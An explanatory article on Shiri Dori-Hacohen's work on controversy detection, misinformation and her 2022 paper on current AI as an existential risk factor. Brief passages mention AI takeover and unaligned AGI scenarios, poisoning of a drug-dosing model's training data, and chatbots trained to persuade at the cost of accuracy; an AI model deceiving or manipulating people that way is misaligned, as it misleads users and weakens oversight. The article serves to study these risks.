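# Shiri Dori-Hacohen on current AI as an existential risk factor

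## Who is Shiri Dori-Hacohen, and what did she learn from studying online controversy?

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen and Benjamin Bucknall argued that artificial intelligence can raise the risk of a catastrophe for humanity without becoming as capable as a person. They wrote that the harm existing systems do to politics and society can make other dangers, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, more likely or harder to handle.

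The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilization never recovers would also count. An existential risk factor is a situation or event that may not itself be such a catastrophe but makes one more likely or weakens our response to it. Ord's example is a war between great powers. Humanity could probably recover from the war itself, but the fighting would push states to build more dangerous weapons and would ruin the cooperation needed to deal with other dangers.

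Most discussion of AI as an existential risk has concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks, though researchers dispute the definition. The fear is that people will build an AGI whose goals conflict with their own and then lose control of it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not dismiss that fear, but they describe another route to disaster. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," Dori-Hacohen told Reuters in March 2023, as quoted in *Shiri Dori-Hacohen*, Qwoted's profile of her for journalists.

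The AI ethics community works mainly on the fairness, accountability and present harms of AI systems, while people who study existential risk worry about larger, rarer events that are mostly still to come. Relations between the two groups have often been cool. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public debate about risk, attributes most dismissals of long-term AI risk to commentators who think there are plenty of short-term risks to worry about instead. It argues that regulators have to deal with both. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered their paper as a bridge between the two fields. Dori-Hacohen came to it from the study of present harms, after about a decade of work on how people encounter disputed information online.

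### Detecting controversy with Wikipedia

Dori-Hacohen earned her first two degrees at the University of Haifa in Israel, according to the University of Connecticut's *E-Hub Participating Faculty*, and has worked at Google and Facebook. She completed her doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2017 under James Allan, a specialist in information retrieval (the science behind search engines). Her dissertation was titled *Controversy Analysis and Detection*.

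Dori-Hacohen worked on the problem of readers who do not know that a topic is disputed. Someone who searches for Issels Treatment will find a persuasive website describing a "comprehensive immunotherapy for cancer", although the American Cancer Society considers the treatment unproven and possibly harmful. *Detecting Controversy on the Web* (2013), which she wrote with Allan, uses this example to argue for an automatic warning whenever a page gives one perspective on a controversial topic. The software must first work out whether the topic is controversial, and a one-sided page may contain no hint of the other side. The paper's method therefore judges a page by the Wikipedia articles most similar to it.

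The software takes the ten most frequent words on the page, ignoring common ones such as "the", and uses them as a query in a search engine restricted to Wikipedia, which returns articles called the page's "neighbours". For the 2013 study, human annotators rated as many of these articles as they could, from 1 (clearly controversial) to 4 (clearly non-controversial). The software then combined the neighbours' ratings (the best version averaged the top four) and labelled the page controversial if the result was below 2.5, the midpoint of the scale.

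To test this, Dori-Hacohen and Allan picked 41 Wikipedia topics, from "Abortion" to "Mary Poppins", searched the web for each title and collected 377 pages for annotators to judge. They tuned the system on 248 pages and tested it on the other 129, of which 49 were controversial. It classified 72.9% of the test pages correctly, a modest improvement on the 62.0% it would have scored by calling every page non-controversial. The published rates imply that it flagged 36 pages, 25 of them correctly, and missed 24 controversial pages. The researchers preferred fewer false alarms, even if that meant missing more controversial pages.

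The more interesting comparison was with sentiment analysis, software that picks out opinionated or emotional language. Such language is common on controversial pages, but people also use it to write about plenty of things that nobody disputes. The sentiment classifier flagged about 116 of the 129 pages, including 44 of the 49 controversial ones, and so scored only 40.3%.

Human raters cannot keep up with the web, and in *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web* (2015) Dori-Hacohen and Allan did without them. Three automatic scores took the place of the ratings:

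- The D score records whether Wikipedia's editors have put a "dispute" tag on the article's discussion page. Only 0.03% of articles had one.
- The C score, between 0 and 1, comes from a statistical model of the article's metadata, such as its length, the length of its discussion page and the number of anonymous editors.
- The M score measures edit wars. It grows with the number and reputation of the editors who undo one another's changes, and ranges from 0 to several billion.

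For each score, the software takes the average or the highest value among the neighbours and checks whether it passes a threshold. It can use one of these yes-or-no results or combine all three, for instance by majority vote. The most accurate version used only edit wars. It classed a page as controversial if the highest M score among eight neighbours passed 2.85 million. On the same 129 test pages, this version reached an accuracy of 0.72, against 0.62 for the best baseline. It classified 93 pages correctly, one fewer than with human raters, and the difference was not statistically significant. The automatic version found more of the controversial pages (31 against 25) but also raised more false alarms (18 against 11).

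So a record of edit wars could stand in for human judgment, at least on this collection. It is much less clear whether the system would do as well across the whole web. The test was small, the researchers had chosen the topics, and for half of those topics they divided the pages between the training and test sets, so some test pages covered topics that were also in the training data. The matching step was also unreliable, because the first Wikipedia article was usually on the page's topic but relevance dropped quickly after that. Dori-Hacohen and Allan acknowledged that the method would miss any controversy that Wikipedia does not cover. *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches* (2018), by outside researchers, faults signals such as mutual reverts for being tied to one platform, and the matching method depends on those signals.

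Dori-Hacohen, Jensen and Allan next turned to Wikipedia itself in *Controversy Detection in Wikipedia Using Collective Classification* (2016). Earlier detectors had mostly examined each article in isolation, but they suspected that controversies cluster, so an article's neighbours could help show whether it was controversial. They first trained a classifier on an article's own features, such as its numbers of revisions and editors. They ran this classifier on pages linked to or from the article, keeping those with the most similar text. Then they fed these predictions and the article's own features into a second classifier.

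The score is the chance that the system ranks a random controversial article above a random uncontroversial one, where 0.5 is guessing. On 1,926 articles, the classifier that used each page alone scored 0.692. Adding the ten most similar neighbours in each link direction raised this to 0.762, while adding ten random neighbours raised it to 0.718. With 300 neighbours the score was 0.800. A version that ignored the article and used only its 300 nearest neighbours scored 0.788, which is strong evidence that controversial articles cluster together. Careful selection of neighbours mattered only when there were few of them, since 300 random ones scored 0.790. On a second collection of 480 articles, the new method was right 74.4% of the time, better than several earlier detectors and slightly below the best one, at 75%. The 2016 paper has a heading that says the method outperforms prior work, but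 the same heading in the dissertation a year later reads "perform comparably".

### Controversial to whom?

All these systems assumed that a topic is equally controversial for everybody. There was some reason to doubt this, because annotators had agreed completely on only 65.1% of the web pages that more than one of them rated in 2013. Another reason was that many scientists were insisting there was "no controversy" over evolution or climate change, while large parts of the public plainly disagreed about both. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan concluded in *Modeling Controversy within Populations* (2017) that the useful question is whether a topic is controversial to a particular group.

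Their measure, contention, is based on the probability that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting stances on the topic. People without a stance conflict with nobody. The researchers rescale the result so that 1 is the highest possible contention, however many stances there are. The 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union split voters 51.9% to 48.1%, which gives a contention of almost exactly 1.00. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, it was 0.16.

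Contention can vary greatly depending on which population is counted, even within one country. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, a preprint of the same work, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) put contention over the 2016 US presidential election at 0.89 among voters. It fell to 0.31 when they included the estimated 41.1% of eligible people who did not vote.

Evolution is the sharpest case of a topic settled in one group and contentious in another. In Pew Research Center surveys, 98% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that humans and other living things had evolved over time, so contention among them was at most about 0.08. Among US adults, 31% said that living things had existed in their present form since the beginning. Climate change showed a similar gap, but on offshore drilling and fracking, scientists were about as divided as the public.

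Besides the Pew surveys, the preprint used decades of Gallup polls, answers to 52 political questions on the website iSideWith, British and American voting records, and nearly 97 million tweets. One of the Twitter topics was "The Dress", a photograph that went viral in 2015 because people disagreed about its colours. In an online poll it reached a contention of 0.88, close to that of a presidential election. Because people wouldn't consider the two equally controversial, the model has a second dimension, importance, which the published version defines as the share of a population that the topic affects. That version also uses the model to predict which Wikipedia articles are controversial.

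The Wikipedia exercise is a more demanding test than the polls, because contention calculated from a poll will reflect the poll's answers whether or not it captures what people mean by controversy. The working version of the formula also treats every pair of different answers as equally opposed, which the researchers themselves thought wrong for stances that lie along a spectrum. This matters for the question in their title, because the climate survey offered three answers. These problems don't undermine the main point, which is that a detector that gives one verdict per topic has to ignore some people's views. Dori-Hacohen later adapted the measure to conflicts of goals among people and AI systems.

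### AuCoDe and the RIET Lab

Dori-Hacohen began turning the detection research into a business before finishing her doctorate. UMass Amherst's *Innovation Challenge 2016 Winners Offer Innovative Marketable Ideas* (2016) reported that her startup, Automated Controversy Detection, won $35,000 in a university business competition that April. The company, which became known as AuCoDe, had three people and over $300,000 in funding by 2019, according to a speaker biography, Sched's *Shiri Dori-Hacohen*.

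Most of the company's traceable funding was public. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, gave it $225,000 for June 2018 to March 2019 to find out whether a real-time controversy signal could help financial institutions reduce risk and increase profits. Crisis management, defence and advertising were possible later markets. According to the grant's summary, research had shown that existing sentiment analysis could not detect controversy. That overstates the published result, which was that one classifier, not trained to detect controversy, did badly on 129 pages. A second NSF grant, listed at $742,421, ran from May 2020 to October 2022. Under this grant, the software was also supposed to detect disinformation, meaning coordinated attempts to spread false information.

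The fullest description of the products comes from a hostile source, the conservative American outlet The Federalist. Its article *U.S. Government Gave $1 Million To AI Startup That Helped Blacklist Companies* (2023) puts the second grant higher, at just over $940,000, and the total at just under $1.2 million. Drawing on the project's own outcomes report, it names a detection model called Squabble; a dashboard called Squint, which showed how controversial or toxic social media content was; and DETOXIFY, a free browser extension that let people blur chosen topics in their own feeds. Squabble and Squint were not open to the public.

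The Federalist calls all this an attack on free speech but offers little evidence for the charge in its headline. It shows that AuCoDe's staff cited a report by the Global Disinformation Index, which supplied advertisers with blacklists, but it doesn't show AuCoDe blacklisting a company. The staff did argue for content moderation. In *Restoring Healthy Online Discourse by Detecting and Reducing Controversy, Misinformation, and Toxicity* (2021), Dori-Hacohen, Sung and colleagues called it invaluable against toxic speech and disinformation campaigns, but warned that efforts to curb false information can backfire when people see them as censorship. By then they considered detection "only part of the equation".

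AuCoDe has very probably closed. The Federalist reported in November 2023 that the company's website was defunct and that, according to an unnamed source close to the company, the business had shut in May. A single anonymous source in an unfriendly article is weak evidence, but the defunct website supports the claim. A University of Connecticut faculty page still described Dori-Hacohen as AuCoDe's founder and board chair in 2026, though the text may have been out of date. Her Qwoted profile leaves the company out, and is probably newer than the faculty page because it gives a slightly larger total for her federal grants.

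The same faculty page lists her as an assistant professor in the University of Connecticut's School of Computing. She founded and directs the university's Reducing Information Ecosystem Threats (RIET) Lab. An information ecosystem is the people, platforms, algorithms and institutions through which a society produces, spreads and judges information. The lab studies disinformation, "weaponized controversy", the erosion of trust, networks of automated accounts and bias in medical information. Her doctoral research aimed to help a single reader notice a dispute, but the lab describes its subjects as threats to democratic nations and approaches them from the standpoint of AI safety as well as AI ethics.

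## How could present-day AI raise existential risk?

Benjamin Bucknall began work on the argument as a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, which, according to Otto Barten, has taken an interest in public awareness of existential risk from AI. AI Safety Support put him in touch with Dori-Hacohen, and they presented an early version, *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor*, at an online workshop on 28 February and 1 March 2022. Gabriel Pedroza and José Hernández-Orallo, two of the workshop's organisers (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2022), commented on the work. The full version appeared that August at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford.

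*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* is a position paper with no experiments or new probability estimates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument as a hypothesis based on documented effects of AI, and they diagram how those effects could lead to catastrophe. By near-term AI they mean systems that already exist, or that developers are working on with a clear path to building and deploying them.

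Earlier researchers had also looked beyond superintelligence. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had distinguished misuse and accidents from "structural" risks, in which an AI system does harm by changing its environment, even if it works as intended and nobody abuses it. In 2018, Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues had given examples of how narrow AI might be enough to pose an existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen added a map linking particular effects of AI to particular catastrophes.

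### Power

Half of the map concerns power, beginning with rivalry between states. An American government commission had warned that the country's technological lead was under threat, and China had published a plan in 2017 to become a leader in AI. One argument is that a shift of power towards China is itself dangerous, a view that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe as centred on Europe and the US. Their other argument is that governments that believe they are in a race may cooperate less, skimp on safety and fund autonomous weapons, whoever is ahead. The second argument is stronger because it depends only on governments believing they are in a race, not on any particular view of China.

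Technology companies can also weaken governments. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides later reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also compare Alphabet's revenue of $183 billion with countries' GDP, which would rank the company 54th in the world. This overstates Alphabet's relative size, because GDP counts only the value an economy adds, while revenue counts everything a company sells. The Australian dispute is better evidence that a company can pressure a legislature.

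Surveillance is the worry in relations between states and their citizens. Governments can use AI to recognise faces and voices, predict crime or try to read emotions from facial expressions. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found such systems in every major region of the world, in democracies as well as autocracies. Private firms supply much of the equipment, and more than 2,000 American police departments had partnerships with Amazon's doorbell company, Ring. The extreme case would be a repressive government that nobody could ever remove, a permanent dystopia that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

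### Information and cybersecurity

The other half concerns information and draws on Dori-Hacohen's earlier field. Search engines and social media earn money from advertising, so their owners train AI systems to keep people looking. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that these systems favour emotional content, especially content that makes people angry, and show users more of what they already believe. Polarised users then spread more misinformation, and hostile governments can exploit the divisions. Convincing fake video also lets politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. On this account, society becomes worse at making decisions together. Researchers dispute how strong these effects are.

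Cybersecurity plays a smaller part. AI can help attackers design attacks, and AI systems are themselves a new target because attackers can corrupt their training data. In one study cited in the paper, adding 8% faulty data to the training data of a drug-dosing system changed the recommended dose by more than 75% for half the patients. AI also helps defenders spot intrusions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think attackers probably have the advantage but acknowledge that the question is open. They treat hacking as an existential danger only because it worsens relations between states.

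### From these effects to catastrophe

Some of the effects would make any danger harder to handle. If voters are polarised, their representatives may refuse to compromise, which would make it harder to pass laws to prevent a catastrophe. An arms race would take money and attention away from everything else, much as some writers feared that COVID-19 was distracting governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

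The remaining links lead to specific dangers. Of these, rivalry between states would probably affect nuclear war the most. If a race between two nuclear powers turned military, a first strike would become more likely, and changes in each side's ability to protect its secrets or steal the other's might add to the danger. Researchers count a large nuclear war as an existential risk because its smoke could cool the planet and cause widespread famine.

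Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe three ways AI could increase the risk from pandemics. First, misinformation can destroy the trust in authorities that the public needs to accept quarantine, masks and vaccines. Second, AI could help malicious people design a pathogen, a possibility the paper calls "admittedly speculative". Third, frightened states might develop biological weapons. The treaty against such weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

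Present-day AI can worsen climate change through misinformation, which makes agreement on policy harder, and through the energy used to train it. The arms race could raise the risk of unaligned AGI, because developers who have learned to cut corners on safety may still do so when they build something far more powerful. AI has little effect on natural risks. It doesn't make an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption more likely, and could only affect how well people prepare and respond.

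The diagram shows all this as arrows in seven colours, each standing for one mechanism.

| Mechanism | Where the arrow starts | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; diverted resources |
| Great power war | Relations between states | Nuclear risk; biological risk |
| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk; social media |
| Carbon emissions | AI itself | Environmental risk |
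| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Stable repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and corporations | Compromised political decisions |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Compromised political decisions; biological risk; environmental risk |

### Why the size of each link matters

None of the arrows shows how strong an effect is. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the strength matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe pandemic over some period, and a 10% chance that society's response fails if one comes. The chance of a severe pandemic with a failed response is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. If misinformation on social media raises the chance of failure to 15%, the total rises by half, to 0.3%, even though AI has not made a pandemic any more likely.

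This is the argument's most persuasive form, but it depends on the jump from 10% to 15%. The diagram would be the same if misinformation raised the chance of failure only to 10.1%, but the total would then go from 0.200% to 0.202%, a change too small ever to detect.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that a failed pandemic response leads to an existential catastrophe. Humanity would recover from most badly handled pandemics. If one failed response in a hundred led to permanent collapse (another invented number), the existential risk would rise from 0.002% to 0.003%. That is still a 50% increase, but from a much smaller base. Judging whether the risk factor deserves attention would require a figure for each of these steps, and the paper gives none.

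Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen answer the point about small numbers by following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that losing humanity's whole future would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a lot. This argument helps only if we know whether AI raises or lowers the risk. They deliberately leave out AI's benefits, though they say that responsible use of AI could do much to help people deal with existential risks. In the example, if AI also sped up vaccine development enough to cut the chance of a failed response to 8%, the total would drop to 0.16%, lower than before AI had any effect.

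So the paper cannot show that AI raises existential risk overall, and it explicitly does not try to work out the net effect. The net effect matters a great deal to anyone who wants to slow down AI as a whole, but not for every decision. For example, a government can require changes to recommendation systems and still pay for AI research on vaccines.

### Counting arrows

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attempt to compare AI's effects once, suggesting that an effect may matter more if it works through several mechanisms or acts on several dangers. They therefore single out rivalry between states as especially important for future research. Surveillance seems less concerning to them because it leads only to a repressive regime. They call such conclusions "speculative at best".

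They write that rivalry acts on five of the six sources of risk in the diagram, but their description of the arrows links it directly to only three: nuclear, biological and unaligned AGI. The other two are probably natural and environmental risks, which an arms race could affect indirectly by diverting resources. But if indirect effects count, they should also count for social media, which worsens political decisions and so makes every danger harder to handle.

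Counting only direct links doesn't settle the matter either. Rivalry has three and social media has two, but the paper earlier lists nuclear war among the dangers that a damaged information ecosystem could make worse. No arrow shows that link, and adding one would give social media three as well. The arrow count therefore doesn't support the claim that rivalry matters most, though the claim may well be right if judged by how severe a nuclear war would be.

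A more general problem is that Ord's definition sets no minimum size for a risk factor. A long recession or a bitter election would also count, because it makes governments worse at handling a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply some threshold, because they exclude the effects of hacking on relations between states and citizens as too small to be an existential risk factor. They don't explain where the threshold lies or how they judged that surveillance passes it. They suggest that later researchers put numbers on the diagram, but warn that this would be difficult and speculative, and they present the paper as only a first step.

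### Newer evidence on the links

Since 2022, the evidence has improved most in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

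Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors.

AI seemed to help people make partial progress. The group with AI had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62. The range is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial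 is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026 or what a trained biologist could do with them.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes how Anthropic tested whether its model could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not. The reviewers noted that this judgment depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The finding also leaves open how much the model would help someone make a known weapon, and a known weapon could be enough to start a pandemic.

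AI's hacking abilities have improved faster. Early in 2025, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales could still describe language models' hacking as rudimentary in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity and biology tasks. A company has little reason to restrict its own product unless it thinks the abilities are real. The restrictions therefore support the first step of the 2022 argument, that AI makes attacks easier. They don't show that attackers gain more than defenders, or that hacking brings nuclear powers closer to war.

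Bales reports that a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, develop most advanced AI models. Two nuclear powers therefore lead the field, as the arms race argument requires. But a count of models doesn't show whether competition has made either country less careful.

The direct link through climate change was always the weakest. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites an estimate that training a single language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, equal to 125 round trips by air between New York and Beijing. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so a thousand such models would add less than a thousandth of one percent. Training now takes far more computing power, so the old figure is a poor guide to current emissions, but the paper gives no reason to think that AI's emissions could make the difference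 between a manageable climate and a catastrophic one. It also cites a figure of 3% to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions, but that covers the whole technology industry. Bales leaves climate out of his list of harms, though he notes that the list is incomplete.

### Later accounts of gradual catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen among the scholars who have widened the debate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

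Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

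Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that AI mostly makes other dangers worse, with a virus or a nuclear weapon still the direct cause of death. Kasirzadeh argues that the harms from AI can themselves add up to the catastrophe, and that the trigger can be fairly small. Her claim is stronger and needs more support. She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. COVID-19 only partly supports her reply, because although the shock spread quickly, the interconnected world got through it without collapsing.

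Bales breaks a similar idea into three separately testable claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of each alone, and the combined effect will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim is the most useful addition to the 2022 paper because Bales explains how the harms might interact. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust hospitals and governments, as COVID-19 nearly did in Britain. Rich people could shield themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

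For the last step, Bales focuses on three outcomes: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that nobody can steer, and an AI takeover that succeeds because society is already in trouble. Bales mentions only in a footnote the possibility central to the 2022 paper, that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war.

Both later accounts also assume more advanced AI than the 2022 paper does. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on AI agents that run much of daily life, and Bales assumes that AI will come to equal or exceed people at many tasks. Neither therefore does much to test the claim that AI can raise existential risk without reaching human level. Like the 2022 paper, Bales sets the benefits of AI aside, but he is more explicit about this limitation, noting that a full assessment would have to show that the benefits don't prevent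 the harms. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations of how the disruptions affect one another. These would need an estimate of the strength of each link, which the 2022 diagram doesn't provide.

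## What does research on misinformation say about her argument?

The information half of the 2022 argument depends on three claims:

- Ranking posts by engagement (how likely people are to click, comment or keep scrolling) spreads divisive or false content.
- That content changes what people believe or whom they trust.
- The change makes a society worse at acting together in a crisis.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites earlier research for the first two claims and argues for the third mostly from the experience of COVID-19. Dori-Hacohen's own studies from these years mostly test whether software can find false or biased content so that people can correct it. Such software could reduce the danger if all three claims are true. But it can find false claims accurately whether or not those claims hurt anyone, so its accuracy isn't evidence that misinformation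 raises existential risk.

### Helping fact-checkers keep up

In their 2021 position paper on online discourse, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues asserted the first two claims without testing them. They came closest to evidence by comparing two websites. Parler, a social network that advertised free speech, left hate speech up, and reporters found misinformation there. ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, has strict moderators and, according to earlier studies, productive discussions. But people who join a forum to have their minds changed are unusual to begin with, so the comparison can't show that moderation made the difference.

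The lab's technical work starts from the problem that fact-checking is slow and the same false claims keep coming back in new words. Claim-matching software searches existing fact-checks for one that covers a new post. In *RIET Lab at CheckThat! 2022*, Shliselberg and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe the system that won them an international claim-matching competition. A fast program first picked 25 candidates for each tweet from about 14,000 checked claims. The system then ranked the candidates by a larger language model's estimate of how probable the tweet's wording would be given each claim.

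The system put the right claim first for 94.3% of the tweets, against 90.4% for the runner-up. The test had only about 200 tweets, so the lead is about eight tweets. The contest was also easier than real fact-checking because every tweet matched exactly one claim in the database. People send fact-checkers many claims that nobody has checked yet.

Matching software also needs training examples, which are scarce for topics that mainstream fact-checkers overlook. Immigrant communities suffer most from this gap. A 2017 measles outbreak hit Somali Americans in Minneapolis hardest, after anti-vaccine campaigners had targeted them. In *SynDy*, Shliselberg, Hale and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, rather than people, write the training labels. Given a topic, their software collects social media posts and has the model identify which claims each post makes, what it is about, and which claims support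 or undermine one another. The researchers then trained smaller, cheaper models on these kinds of labels and compared them with models trained on human ones, using scores from 0 to 1.

| Task | No task-specific training | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tweets to fact-checked claims | 0.824 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Grouping by topic, first dataset | 0.660 | 0.753 | 0.702 |
| Grouping by topic, second dataset | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
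| Telling whether one claim supports another | not tested | 0.907 | 0.863 |

AI labels were therefore good enough to be useful, and for claim matching they were as good as human labels. But the team left cross-language work for later, although much of the misinformation aimed at these communities is not in English.

The lab worked on SynDy with Meedan, a non-profit whose software lets people forward a doubtful message on WhatsApp and receive a fact-check written by a person. Over 230,000 people a year use these services, so better matching could affect many people. Neither study measured whether people believe the fact-checks they receive or behave differently afterwards.

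### Fairness via AI and biased information

Biased information can do harm even when it is strictly true, in which case no fact-checker would flag it. Dori-Hacohen, Montenegro and colleagues (2021) coined the word "bisinformation" for it in *Fairness via AI*. Their example is stating how common an illness is in a racial group without mentioning social causes such as poverty and racism. The figure may be correct, but a medical student could conclude that the racial difference is biological. Other bisinformation is false, such as the long-debunked theory that a "salt gene" explains high blood pressure among Black Americans.

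The paper's title refers to its proposal to use AI to find and reduce unfairness in society itself, beginning with medical information. Most research on fairness in AI tries to remove bias from AI systems, but systems trained on data from an unequal society will keep learning its biases. Dori-Hacohen and her co-authors argued that their approach would be a better use of research effort than standard fairness work, but offered no data to support the comparison.

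Three years later, the group tested the idea on lecture notes, slides and articles from the University of Washington's medical school. In *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence* (Salavati, Song and colleagues, 2024), senior medical students and other trained annotators reviewed 12,647 pages and marked 4,105 excerpts. The researchers counted 1,116 of these as biased with respect to sex, gender, race, ethnicity, age or geography. They added 4,391 unmarked passages that mentioned a social group and trained a small language model to tell the biased passages from the rest.

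The best version caught 81.2% of the biased passages, and 50.4% of the passages it flagged were biased. At those rates, it would find about 906 of the 1,116 biased passages, miss 210, and raise roughly 890 false alarms. That is acceptable for a first screening, because experts would check every flag and the researchers preferred false alarms to missed cases.

But the count of 1,116 doesn't measure how many statements were wrong or harmful. It includes statements that annotators would have accepted with a proper citation, and some they could not agree on. One flagged passage says doctors should suspect cancer of the oesophagus when someone over 40 starts having trouble swallowing solid food. The annotator only asked whether this was a medical fact about that age group. So the model learned partly to spot missing references.

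The group has kept working on these materials. *Towards Fairer Health Recommendations* (2024) tries to find better examples of unbiased text by working out which sense of an ambiguous word the writer meant. In *AI-Powered Detection of Inappropriate Language in Medical School Curricula* (2025), Salavati, Song and colleagues looked for outdated or exclusionary terms and found that small models trained for the task mostly did much better than two versions of Llama 3, a general-purpose model from 2024. Far stronger general-purpose models now exist, so the comparison may no longer hold.

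Any link between this research and existential risk depends on trust. *Fairness via AI* notes that hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines was higher among racial and ethnic minorities, and that many African Americans understandably distrust the medical establishment. Low trust could weaken the response to a worse pandemic. But the distrust may come more from how doctors have treated these groups than from anything people read, and none of the studies measured its effect on patients.

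### What feeds and chatbots do to opinion

The evidence that ranking promotes divisive content is fairly good. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said it made them feel worse about their opponents.

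The evidence that algorithms promote false content is weaker, and some of it suggests that they reduce it. The largest experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Without the algorithm, people saw more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ordinary algorithm during the study to reduce misinformation. The experiment may therefore have made the algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it ordinarily is.

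Switching feeds had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. This is a problem for the 2022 argument, which blames ranking algorithms for extreme polarisation. However, the switch could have had effects that cancelled out, since people spent less time on the platforms and saw less incivility on Facebook, but also saw more political content.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They targeted only posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, which they found with a language model. For ten days, their software moved these posts up in some people's feeds and down in others', without removing anything. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0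 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points cooler on average, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer.

This is the clearest evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. The 2-point effect is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and a platform could make the same change for hundreds of millions of people. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would grow, level off or fade over several years. It also measured only dislike, and people can dislike the other party without refusing to follow quarantine rules.

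Since 2022, chatbots have given AI a more direct way to influence opinion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

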